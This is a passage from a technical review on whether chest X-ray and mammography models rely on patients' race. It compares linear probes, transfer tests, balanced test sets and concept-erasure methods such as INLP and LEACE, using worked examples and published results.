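The pulse oximeter is the best-established source of race information, because Velichkovska and colleagues could compare two ways of measuring oxygen in the same patients. Chest X-rays carry the strongest race signal, but its source is the least well explained. Gichoya and colleagues tested age, sex, disease and body-build data together, and these gave less than 6% of the separation that the images give on this scale.

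## Why readable race information need not be used

A t-SNE plot or a probe takes only the representation as input, not the weights of the prediction head, which determine how the representation affects the prediction. A probe can therefore recover race perfectly from a model's representation even when the model's predictions don't depend on race.

### A model with two features

Suppose a representation has just two numbers. The first, d, measures disease. The second, r, is +1 for Black patients and −1 for White patients. The head computes

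p = σ(w₁d + w₂r)

A probe for race is right every time, whatever the weights are, because it can simply copy r.

With weights (2, 0), the head multiplies r by zero, so two patients with the same d get the same probability whether r is −1 or +1.

With weights (2, 0.5), this model gives a Black patient with d = 0 a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.62 and a White patient with d = 0 a probability of σ(−0.5) = 0.38. The two patients are equally ill in the representation, so this model relies on race.

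Because both models have the same representations, their probe scores are identical, and so are their t-SNE plots if the program uses the same random seed. Even a careful plot or probe therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

Comparing outputs between racial groups doesn't show whether the head uses race either. If the weights stay at (2, 0) but d averages +0.5 among Black patients and −0.5 among White patients, a Black patient with the average d gets σ(1) = 0.73 and a White patient with the average d gets σ(−1) = 0.27, although the head gives race no weight. The outputs should differ if the Black patients in the data really are sicker. If d overstates their illness, the model is biased, but the error is in how the backbone computes d.

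Real representations have no number reserved for race, but similar arithmetic applies. If the average representations of two groups differ by a vector Δ, their average totals before σ differ by w·Δ. This difference is 0, 1 and 2 in the three examples, and the largest comes from a head that gives the race number no weight.

A large representation can also contain information that no output uses. The chest X-ray networks that Glocker and colleagues trained compute 14 outputs, each from a weighted sum of the same 1,024 numbers. These sums can respond to at most 14 independent directions, so the representation can change along the other 1,010 without changing any prediction. A probe can use all 1,024 directions, including those that don't affect the predictions.

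### The dispute over the transfer test

*Reading Race*, the 2021 preprint by Gichoya's team, inferred reliance directly from readable race information. The team trained a network to detect disease in MIMIC X-rays, froze its backbone and trained a new final layer to predict race, which is a linear probe. It gave AUROCs of 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for White patients. A network trained to recognise individual patients gave 0.83 to 0.90, which is less surprising because that task rewards keeping any stable trait.

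In the preprint, Gichoya and colleagues conclude that disease models probably pick up signs of race that nobody meant them to learn, and then use those signs in their predictions. But their test replaces the disease head with a newly trained one, so it can't show whether the original head used race. They left the test out of the main text of the 2022 journal version, though they kept the claim that models appear to make use of race. Other researchers still probe for demographic information to help explain unequal performance, as in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*.

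In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), the preprint of their 2023 study, Glocker, Jones and colleagues used the same chest X-rays from CheXpert and MIMIC to dispute the inference. They started with a toy problem in which every object has a colour (blue or orange), a shape (cross or circle) and two measurements, x₁ and x₂.

If colour depends only on x₁ and shape only on x₂, a network trained to predict colour can keep x₁ and drop x₂. If it drops x₂, a probe for shape will fail.

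Now suppose colour depends on x₁ + x₂ and shape depends on x₁ − x₂. The network needs both measurements to predict the colour, and a probe can combine them differently to get the shape right every time, even though knowing the shape doesn't help predict the colour.

Finally, suppose nearly all the crosses are blue and nearly all the circles are orange. Solving one task now largely solves the other, so a network trained to classify colour may be using shape.

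A probe can therefore recover shape perfectly even when shape is irrelevant to colour. Glocker and colleagues consider a disease model potentially safe if race and disease merely share features. Where race should play no part in a diagnosis, they advise against models in which the predictions of race and disease are tied together. That advice is too strict if it covers diseases whose prevalence really differs by race, because the output of any accurate model will then track race to some extent.

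### Must the probe succeed if a model relies on race?

Glocker and colleagues say that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model relies on race information. They compare it to "a diagnostic test that has 100% sensitivity but unknown specificity". The two-feature example confirms that a successful probe isn't sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary needs some qualification.

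The head computes a weighted sum of the representation, so it is itself a kind of linear probe. If Black patients tend to get higher sums than White patients, the head's weights predict race better than chance, and the best linear probe must do at least as well. A probe that truly scored 0.5 would rule out such a difference.

A probe AUROC near 0.5 is compatible with a small difference between groups in the model's scores. Suppose a probe separates Black and White patients without the disease at an AUROC of 0.53, which is close to chance. If the model's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the average score could still differ between them by 0.11 standard deviations. A cut-off that gives false alarms for 20% of these patients overall would then give them for about 21.5% of one group and 18.5% of the other.

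A linear probe can also miss race information that a linear head uses. In the earlier example, a linear probe scored 0.5 because race showed only in whether two numbers had the same sign, which a multilayer probe would detect. If each number is +1 or −1 and half of the Black patients have two +1s, a head with weights (1, 1) gives Black patients a total of +2 or −2 and White patients a total of 0. The probabilities are then 0.88 or 0.12 for Black patients and 0.5 for White patients, so a cut-off of 0.7 flags half of the Black patients and none of the White ones.

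No probe on the last layer can detect race information that the backbone has used and then discarded. For example, Black patients at a hospital might have more fluid around the lungs on average, but doctors might record it less reliably, so that the label is equally common in both groups. A network trained on those labels could encode race in its early layers and subtract the excess from its estimate of fluid. If the estimates then had the same distribution in both groups, and nothing else in the representation tracked race, even a perfect probe would score 0.5. Yet the network would give a Black patient a lower score than a White patient with the same amount of fluid. Exact cancellation is unlikely, and a probe on an earlier layer could detect the race information, but it is still too strong to claim that last-layer probes have 100% sensitivity.

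### Networks that had no chance to learn race

Glocker and colleagues then ran the transfer test on networks that couldn't have learned to distinguish racial groups from their training data. One learned to detect disease from White patients only. Another learned to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet and had never processed an X-ray. A third had random weights. These are the AUROCs for White, Asian and Black patients, in that order:

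| Frozen backbone | CheXpert | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.70, 0.75, 0.67 | 0.67, 0.73, 0.68 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77, 0.79, 0.78 | 0.77, 0.79, 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77, 0.79, 0.79 | 0.79, 0.77, 0.80 |
| Disease, all patients | 0.78, 0.80, 0.78 | 0.80, 0.77, 0.81 |
| Race (whole network trained) | 0.96, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 |

In CheXpert, training on disease in all three racial groups made race hardly any easier to read than training on photographs did. In MIMIC, it added about 0.03 for White and Black patients, but most of that gain also appeared in the network trained only on White patients. The pattern was even clearer for sex, which a new layer could identify in CheXpert with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.94 from a network trained on disease only in men.

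An AUROC near 0.78 therefore isn't evidence that training on disease taught the network to recognise race, because general visual features are enough to reach it and all the disease networks started from the ImageNet weights. But if the backbone's features contain useful race information, training can lead the head to give it weight, even if the backbone didn't learn it from medical data. These controls undermine the preprint's argument for reliance, but they don't rule out that the disease models rely on race.

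Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found the same problem in language models. Their networks classified pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first. They trained one set of networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied in these pairs, it couldn't help with the task, much as race can't help a network trained only on data from White patients. They then probed the networks for tense, using new sentences in both past and present.

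The probe was 82.8% accurate on a network trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% on one trained on the same number of mixed-tense sentences, where chance was 50%. Results were similar for whether the subject was singular or plural, at 78.8% and 79.5%.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represented individual words at the start of training. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random numbers, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same type of network trained on the full data. Accuracy was still above chance, and again about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

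Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which no such outside knowledge could interfere. The network received two strings of letters and classified whether they began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted a "c" later in half of the strings, chosen at random, so it had no bearing on the answer. A probe still detected which strings contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. It also did so in versions where the "c" partly or fully revealed the answer, so the probe's success didn't distinguish useful information from noise.

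Smaller networks encoded less information about the irrelevant letter while doing the task equally well. This is consistent with the point that a representation of 1,024 numbers has room for information the task doesn't require. Training rewards correct answers, but it doesn't reward the network for removing information it doesn't need. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative probe result can be more informative than a positive one.

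Their experiments show that unneeded information can survive training, but we can't use them to estimate how often the race information in medical models is unneeded. Unlike a randomly placed letter, race correlates with the labels. Pleural effusion, for example, is less common among Black patients in both X-ray datasets.

Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, repeated the single-race control on mammograms. They trained networks to classify breast density into four standard categories, using images from Black women, White women or both. A new layer then predicted race with AUROCs of 0.81, 0.83 and 0.79 respectively, compared with 0.95 for a network trained to predict race. Training on both groups didn't make race easier to read, since that network's AUROC was slightly lower than the other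 two.

All three networks were also about equally accurate for every group, between 80.2% and 83.0%. This was true even for Asian women, who weren't in the training data and had 73% of their test examinations in the two densest categories, compared with 41% for Black women. Khara and colleagues say this gives confidence that the networks don't use race to predict density. The single-race networks support that conclusion, because they couldn't learn that density differs by race and still did nearly as well. Equal accuracy alone would be weaker evidence, since a model can rely on race and still be equally accurate for each group.

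### Balanced test sets and the gap that remained

If the chest X-ray models' reliance on race harmed Black patients, the harm should show up in the error rates for those patients. Glocker and colleagues set each model's cut-off so that, across all patients, it wrongly flagged 20% of the X-rays without a given label, and then compared the groups at that cut-off.

Such a comparison can mislead when the groups differ in other ways. In CheXpert, Black patients were 56 years old on average and White patients were 64. A young patient with mild disease may be easier to mistake for a healthy one, whatever the patient's race. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the original test sets, repeating some X-rays, so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same share of each diagnosis.

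| Error | White, original | Black, original | White, balanced | Black, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-ray called "no finding", CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Abnormal X-ray called "no finding", MIMIC | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Missed pleural effusion, CheXpert | 23% | 29% | 22% | 28% |
| Missed pleural effusion, MIMIC | 16% | 21% | 15% | 20% |

Balancing the sample removed the gap for "no finding" in CheXpert and most of it in MIMIC. Differences in age and illness therefore seem to explain the gap better than the models' treatment of race. But a hospital's patients are not a balanced sample, so the models would still wrongly call its Black patients healthy more often.

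The gap for pleural effusion hardly changed. In MIMIC, the model ranked Black patients about as accurately as White patients (AUROC 0.90 and 0.89 on the balanced set), but it gave Black patients lower scores. It missed more of their effusions and raised fewer false alarms (a rate of 16%, compared with 22% for White patients). In CheXpert, it also ranked Black patients somewhat less accurately (AUROC 0.85, compared with 0.87).

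A head with a negative weight on race would produce lower scores. But smaller effusions would also get lower scores, and the balanced sets match patients on whether they have an effusion, not on how much fluid there is. Label errors could also explain the lower scores. Glocker and colleagues point out that resampling can't correct for systematic misdiagnosis of one group, because the wrong labels remain in the balanced set.

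They also tested each model on the other dataset and found similar gaps, which they take as a sign that the gaps come from the test patients rather than the models. But the models could still be responsible. In both training sets, Black patients had fewer effusions and more X-rays labelled "no finding" than White patients, so both models could have learned the same shortcut and applied it to the other dataset.

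### Teaching a network race on purpose

To test whether race information helps with diagnosis, Glocker and colleagues trained a multitask network with one backbone and separate heads for disease, race and sex. The race head reached AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97, so the shared representation must encode race strongly. Yet the network detected disease about as well as the ordinary network did. In CheXpert, the AUROCs for "no finding" and pleural effusion were both 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary network. In MIMIC, they stayed at 0.85 and 0.90, respectively. They suggest that race and sex are not informative for detecting disease in this setting.

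They consider the objection that an ordinary disease network may already encode race so well that teaching it race adds nothing. They reply that if so, the transfer test on the ordinary network should score about as high as the multitask network's race head, but it scored about 0.17 lower. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a head can also rely on incomplete race information.

Overall AUROC is also poorly suited to detecting reliance. White patients make up 77% of the X-rays in MIMIC, and lowering every Black patient's score by the same amount would leave the ranking within each group unchanged. Error rates at the fixed cut-off are more sensitive, and in MIMIC they did change:

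| Pleural effusion in MIMIC | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, ordinary network | 16% | 21% |
| Missed, multitask network | 14% | 26% |
| False alarms, ordinary network | 22% | 15% |
| False alarms, multitask network | 23% | 11% |

The gap in missed effusions grew from 5 to 12 percentage points. We would expect the gap to grow if the network used race as a shortcut, because effusion labels are much less common among Black patients in MIMIC. Training therefore favors lower scores for these patients when the image is ambiguous.

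Glocker and colleagues describe the two networks' performance as comparable and don't draw this conclusion. The result comes from one multitask network per dataset, but the change is much larger than the variation of about 0.004 they typically saw when retraining the ordinary MIMIC network. In CheXpert, where effusion rates differ less (41% and 33%), the gap grew only from 6 to 8 points, which could be chance. The multitask MIMIC network was also deliberately trained on race, so its result doesn't show that the ordinary one uses the same shortcut. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that race information has no effect on these predictions.

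### Plotting the outputs as well as the representation

In the last part of the study, Glocker and colleagues compared the representation with the outputs on the balanced CheXpert test set. They drew PCA and t-SNE plots of the representation and plotted the head's totals for "no finding" and pleural effusion. Each plot shows 1,000 X-rays from each racial group.

For the ordinary network, disease separated clearly and younger patients gathered near "no finding", but race and sex showed no obvious patterns. The only visible trace of race was a slight shift in the effusion outputs for Black patients. A reader relying on the t-SNE plot would have missed race information that a linear layer recovers with an AUROC of 0.78.

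In the multitask network, sex dominated the first PCA direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. PCA directions are always at right angles, so the right angles alone don't support Glocker and colleagues' suggestion that disease and race may be largely unrelated in the outputs. It matters more whether the racial groups differ along the direction that separates disease.

They tested this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the full distribution of a measurement in two groups. A small p-value means that a difference as large as the observed one would be rare if the distributions were the same. None of the three pairs of racial groups differed significantly along the multitask network's disease direction. Only Asian and Black patients differed significantly along the ordinary network's main disease direction (p = 0.019).

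The ordinary network's outputs did differ by race. Its effusion output was distributed differently for Black patients than for White patients (p = 0.00025) and Asian patients (p < 0.0001), and its "no finding" output differed between Asian patients and both other groups. Since the test set was balanced for age and diagnosis, these differences are better evidence of an association with race than any plot of the representation. But they could arise whether the head uses race or a disease feature whose values differ between the groups.

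Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models use race, directly or indirectly, but they warn that visual inspection can miss weak correlations and that the cause of the effusion gap remains unknown.

### A foundation model with group differences along the disease directions

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023), the same team got a more worrying result from a foundation model. Its developers had pretrained it on everyday photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They offered it through an interface that returns the representation of any X-ray but doesn't let users change the backbone.

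The team compared this model with their ordinary CheXpert network on a balanced test set. In both, the first three PCA directions separated "no finding" from pleural effusion. They tested whether pairs of racial groups, and men and women, also differed along these directions. The significant differences were:

| PCA direction | CheXpert network | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| First | Asian–Black | Asian–Black, Black–White, male–female |
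| Second | Asian–Black, Black–White | All three racial pairs, male–female |
| Third | White–Asian | White–Asian, Asian–Black, male–female |

That makes 4 of 12 comparisons for the CheXpert network and 10 of 12 for the foundation model. The conclusions held when the analysis included only one X-ray per patient. The three directions accounted for 53% of the variance in the CheXpert network but 37% in the foundation model, which suggests that more of the foundation model's representation is unrelated to these diseases.

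A difference along these directions matters more than a high probe score, because a disease head is likely to weight them heavily. In the two-feature example, d itself differs between the groups, so the outputs can differ even if the head ignores everything else about race. But the p-values don't show how large the differences are, and PCA doesn't take the head's weights into account.

Glocker and colleagues therefore trained three disease heads on the frozen representation, one linear and two with hidden layers. They measured performance with Youden's J, the share of diseased patients a model flags minus the share of other patients it flags. For pleural effusion, J was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the same model's average across groups. For "no finding", it was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women. These gaps appeared with all three heads and were substantially larger than the CheXpert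 network's.

The gaps may not come from reliance on race. The foundation model also performed worse than the CheXpert network overall, and its representation may capture effusions less well in Black patients. Two models are too few to tell whether models that encode race more strongly have larger gaps. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* and *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* examine this relationship across many models.

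Before measuring any error rates, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) argued in the preprint *Risk of Bias in Chest X-ray Foundation Models* that if a backbone separates patients by a protected attribute, a model built on it will probably learn separate mechanisms for the subgroups. They had criticised a similar inference a year earlier. The final version adds performance tests and says that biases in the features "may not necessarily be problematic". The preprint's argument about freezing the backbone is stronger. A user who can't retrain the backbone can't correct a disease feature that is less accurate for Black patients, and can only change how the head weights it. Testing whether the head relies on race requires intervening on the representation, for instance by removing the race information and checking whether the predictions change.

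## Removing race from a representation to test whether predictions depend on it

If a model's predictions depend on the race information in its representation, removing that information should change them. To test this, researchers alter each patient's representation until a classifier can no longer recover race from it (concept erasure), then run the prediction again. Almost any damage to a representation makes predictions worse, so they also erase random directions and check whether erasing race worsens predictions more.

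Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced this design for language models. They studied BERT, which predicts words from their context and represents each word as 768 numbers. With the word itself visible in the input, BERT's prediction was right 94% of the time. They removed six grammatical properties, one at a time, and measured its accuracy again:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Same number of random directions |
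|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase quite well, yet removing that information did no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy didn't correlate with the damage from removal. The first row also shows why the random control matters. Removing grammatical relations did severe damage, but the method deleted 738 of 768 directions, and deleting 738 random ones did nearly as much.

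As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the true label of the erased property and retrained its last layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the loss. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other useful information.

### How the erasure works

Let z be a patient's representation, a the race label (1 for Black, 0 for White) and ā the fraction of patients who are Black. Let Δ be the average representation of Black patients minus that of White patients.

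Residualisation regresses each number in the representation on race and keeps what the regression doesn't explain:

z′ = z − β(a − ā), where β = Σᵢ(aᵢ − ā)zᵢ / (Σᵢ(aᵢ − ā)² + α)

With α = 0, β is exactly Δ, so the method moves both groups to the same average. A positive α makes this a ridge regression, which shrinks β slightly. The formula needs the recorded race of every patient, including the test patients.

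Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, doesn't need race labels once fitted. It trains a linear probe with weights w and removes the direction that the probe used:

z′ = z − w(w·z)/‖w‖²

The old probe now gives every patient the same score. A new probe can usually still find some race information in another direction, so the method trains one, removes its direction too, and repeats these steps until no linear probe predicts race better than guessing.

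LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does the job in one step. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any of the usual training losses, exactly when all groups have the same average representation. LEACE is the smallest edit of the form "multiply by a matrix and add a constant" that achieves this. For two groups it reduces to

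z′ = z − Δ · [ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ]

where μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. The fraction is a single number for each patient, proportional to the best linear guess of the patient's race from the representation. So LEACE and residualisation both subtract a multiple of Δ. Residualisation sets the multiple from the recorded race and LEACE from the guess.

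Belrose and colleagues give a four-point example that adapts well to patients. Suppose d is +1 for patients who are ill and −1 for those who are not, r is +1 for Black patients and −1 for others, and illness and race are unrelated. The representation is (d, d + r), so its second number combines illness and race.

| Patient | Original | After one INLP round | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, ill | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
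| White, ill | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Black, well | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| White, well | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

The first INLP probe predicts race exactly from the second number minus the first, and INLP removes that direction. A new probe on what remains still has an AUROC of 0.75 for race. The second round removes the only direction left, which puts all four patients at (0, 0) and destroys the information about illness. LEACE removes race completely and leaves illness intact. Residualisation does the same, and gives the same four points here.

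With 768 or more dimensions, each INLP round does much less damage, but the damage adds up. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that deletes the direction Δ. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the rest of the space less.

### Is a random direction a fair comparison?

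Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with different erasers. Here is BERT's word accuracy after each erasure, with the result for the same number of random directions in brackets:

| Property removed | INLP | Single projection per class | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
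| Part of speech, fine | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so the test gave no evidence that BERT used those two properties. With the other two methods, removing the property always did more damage. The choice of removal method can therefore change the conclusion, and a crude method can make a model seem far more dependent on a property than it is.

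Removing a random direction is a weak control for removing race. With two groups, LEACE removes one direction. A random direction in a representation of 1,024 numbers holds, on average, about a thousandth of the total variation, so removing it will hardly affect predictions. The race direction may hold much more because it overlaps with age, body size or illness, and removing it could worsen predictions for that reason alone. A fairer test would compare race with random directions that hold as much variation, or with other patient attributes.

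### Keeping the head or training a new one

After the erasure, researchers can feed the altered representation to the model's original prediction head to test whether the existing model's predictions depended on what the erasure removed. They can instead train a new head on the altered representation to test whether a model needs the removed information, given everything that remains.

For the same four patients, a head that adds the two numbers gives totals of 3 for the ill Black patient, 1 for the ill White patient, −1 for the well Black patient and −3 for the well White patient. This head relies on race, since equally ill patients get different totals. After LEACE, both ill patients get 2 and both well patients get −2, so the ill White patient's probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

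However, the AUROC for illness is 1 both before and after race is removed, because the ill patients always rank above the well ones. A newly trained head would also score 1. Anyone who measured only the drop in AUROC would conclude that race made no difference, but with a cut-off of 0.8 the original head would miss every ill White patient.

Keeping the head also has a weakness, because a change in predictions doesn't prove that the head used race itself. By the formula above, LEACE changes a linear head's total by a multiple of w·Δ, where w now stands for the head's weights. Since w·Δ is the difference between the two groups' average totals, the predictions change whenever those averages differ, whatever the reason. In the earlier model with weights (2, 0), the head gave race no weight, but the disease number averaged +0.5 for Black patients and −0.5 for White patients. LEACE would remove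 that difference and move the average patient in each group to a probability of 0.5, from 0.73 and 0.27 respectively.

Belrose and colleagues ran both versions on a task with real consequences for fairness, predicting people's professions from short biographies. They erased gender from BERT's representations and measured how much the rate of correct identification differed between men and women, combined over all professions:

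| Head | Accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original head, original representation | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Original head, gender erased | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| New head, gender erased | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Retraining undid about two-thirds of the improvement. Erasure had equalised the averages for men and women overall, but men and women within a single profession could still differ, and the new head could use those differences. Testing with the original head makes sense for a hospital that has already installed a model, but retraining is the more realistic test for a foundation model, because its users train their own heads.

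### Twenty-four attributes in chest X-rays

Kim and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on medical images, using 230,697 frontal chest X-rays from 60,518 patients in MIMIC. They took frozen embeddings from six foundation models and tested 24 attributes: age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 illnesses from hospital diagnosis codes. For each attribute, they used ridge residualisation to remove its linear component from the embeddings, trained a new logistic regression to predict each of ten X-ray findings, and recorded how far the AUROC fell. They did this for all 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and model. For race, they compared only Black and White patients, which left 182,084 images. With that many images, their ridge penalty (α = 1) has almost no effect, so the method removed nearly all of the average difference between the two groups' embeddings.

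| Attribute | Probe AUROC | Average fall in AUROC for findings | Rank of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 | 1 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 | 2 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.011 | 4 |
| Anaemia | 0.672 | 0.009 | 5 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.0015 | 14 |
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 | 21 |

Age ranked third, at 0.012. A probe could detect race more easily than heart failure, but removing heart failure reduced performance twelve times as much as removing race did. The ranking was nearly the same in all six models, although they differed in design and some had been trained only on everyday photographs.

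The association between attribute and finding predicted the drop in performance after removing the attribute much better than the probe score did. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio, for example the odds of fluid in the lungs among patients with heart failure divided by the odds among patients without it. The absolute value of its logarithm explained 50.6% of the variation in the drop over the 1,440 combinations. Among the yes-or-no attributes, adding the probe score explained only another 0.6%. This makes sense, because training is unlikely to give much weight to an attribute that doesn't help predict the finding.

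Race fits the rule poorly, though. Its average association with the findings was slightly stronger than age's (0.237 against 0.226 on the log scale), but removing age reduced performance eight times as much as removing race did. Kim and colleagues say race's association is concentrated in a few findings and comes largely from illnesses that are more common in one group.

Using diagnosis codes may be circular, since a doctor may diagnose heart failure partly from the X-ray. But the relationship between odds ratio and the drop in performance after removal was almost as steep for the 19 attributes that don't depend on chest imaging. The relationship didn't transfer reliably from one finding to another. When each finding was left out in turn, the fitted line predicted the drops for six of the ten and did worse than a simple average for the other four.

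### What a cost of 0.0015 supports

A fall of 0.0015 doesn't rule out that a model relies on race, because removing race would barely lower AUROC even if the model made full use of it. In MIMIC, 27% of scans from White patients and 16% of scans from Black patients are labelled with pleural effusion. A model that fully exploited this difference would give a Black patient roughly half the odds of effusion that it gave a White patient whose image looked the same. If its AUROC were 0.90 and a fifth of the scans were from Black patients, its D on the squared-distance scale used earlier would be about 3.28, of which race would contribute about 0.06. Removing race would then lower the AUROC by only about 0.002.

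Kim and colleagues' result suggests that a new linear classifier can rank patients almost as well without the linear race signal. It doesn't rule out a sizeable effect of race on individual predictions for some findings. Because they trained a new classifier after each removal, they didn't test whether an existing head used that signal. They also limit their claim to linear use of race information.

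### The gap that removal did not narrow

Kim and colleagues also compared how well the classifiers worked for White, Black, Asian and other patients. For each finding, they took the highest AUROC among the four groups minus the lowest. This gap averaged 0.069 over nine models (the original six and three trained on data that overlap with MIMIC), against a race cost of 0.0015. They then removed race and two heart conditions from the six models and measured the gap again:

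| Removed | Average race gap in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.071 |
| Race | 0.070 |
| Heart failure and atrial fibrillation | 0.079 |
| All three | 0.079 |

In a separate test, they removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together. AUROC fell by 0.026, but the gaps between sexes and between age groups didn't change systematically. They conclude that the race gap doesn't come from a linear race signal and probably reflects differences between groups in how the findings appear and how common they are.

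The gap is the highest of four noisy estimates minus the lowest, so it would be positive even if the model worked equally well for everyone. Kim and colleagues point out that their interval for the gap, 0.027 to 0.183, excludes zero, but this is weak evidence of a real difference because a gap defined this way can't be negative. Averaged over findings, the AUROC was nearly the same in all four groups (0.752 to 0.767), so no group was much worse off overall. Some of the 0.069 gap is probably noise from the smaller groups, which no erasure could remove.

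A uniform shift in one group's scores also wouldn't show up in AUROC gaps. The gaps in false-alarm rates were larger than the AUROC gaps, at 0.14 to 0.17 for age and race, but the removal tests covered only AUROC.

Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues were more optimistic in an earlier study, *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023), which removed age, sex and race together from the embeddings of three chest X-ray models. Before the removal, the odds of pleural effusion predicted from one model's embeddings were 50% lower for Black patients than for White patients of the same age and sex. Afterwards the difference was exactly zero, as the method guarantees. Differences in AUROC between subgroups also narrowed in most cases. For pleural effusion in one model, the gap below the overall AUROC shrank from 12.5% to 7.8%. But the MIMIC test set had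 only 257 patients, 45 of them Black and 7 Asian, so changes of this size in MIMIC could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues' larger test is better evidence on this point.

### Erasing sex, race and age with LEACE

Askari and Golnari looked at error rates instead of AUROC. They used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the CheXpert embeddings of their 15,000 patients, then trained new disease heads. They also trained new probes to check how much demographic information was left:

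| Model and attribute | Linear probe, before and after | Multilayer probe, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, race | 0.704 → 0.512 | 0.683 → 0.591 |
| BiomedCLIP, age | 0.746 → 0.442 | 0.820 → 0.561 |
| BiomedCLIP, sex | 0.893 → 0.564 | 0.914 → 0.794 |
| RAD-DINO, race | 0.802 → 0.541 | 0.804 → 0.666 |
| RAD-DINO, age | 0.872 → 0.511 | 0.853 → 0.692 |
| RAD-DINO, sex | 0.998 → 0.683 | 0.998 → 0.994 |

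The linear scores don't all drop to 0.5. Askari and Golnari suggest this is because they fitted LEACE on single X-rays but probed each patient's average embedding.

Their main fairness measure was the underdiagnosis rate, the share of X-rays with disease that the model calls "no finding". The gap is a group's rate minus that of the largest group. These are averages for multilayer heads over three runs:

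| Group | BiomedCLIP, before and after | RAD-DINO, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 → 0.054 | 0.136 → 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 → 0.035 | 0.069 → 0.051 |
| Black patients | 0.095 → 0.044 | 0.106 → 0.096 |

For patients under 40, the fall on BiomedCLIP was 0.113 (95% interval 0.073 to 0.153). The Black–White gap roughly halved on BiomedCLIP, though the interval for that change included zero, and barely changed on RAD-DINO. Erasure lowered disease AUROC by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

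With only three runs, the interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average, so the change of 0.051 in the Black–White gap would have been convincing only if its standard deviation between runs were below about 0.02. Each run also tested only 3,000 patients, of whom perhaps 150 were Black if the sample resembles the rest of CheXpert. All three runs drew on the same 15,000 people, so the intervals don't cover the variation we'd expect with a new set of patients.

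Askari and Golnari erased three attributes at once, so even a clear change in the Black–White gap would be hard to attribute to race. Black patients in CheXpert are on average about eight years younger than White patients, and the models underdiagnose younger patients more often, so removing age alone might narrow the racial gap. Erasing race and age in separate tests would distinguish their effects.

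These results don't contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that removing age left the age gaps in AUROC unchanged, since error rates can change when AUROC doesn't.

Askari and Golnari also measured privacy and found that erasure didn't make it harder to tell whether a patient was in the training data.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Linear erasure equalises only the groups' averages. In the earlier example where race showed only in whether two numbers had the same sign, the groups already have the same average, so LEACE would leave the representation unchanged.

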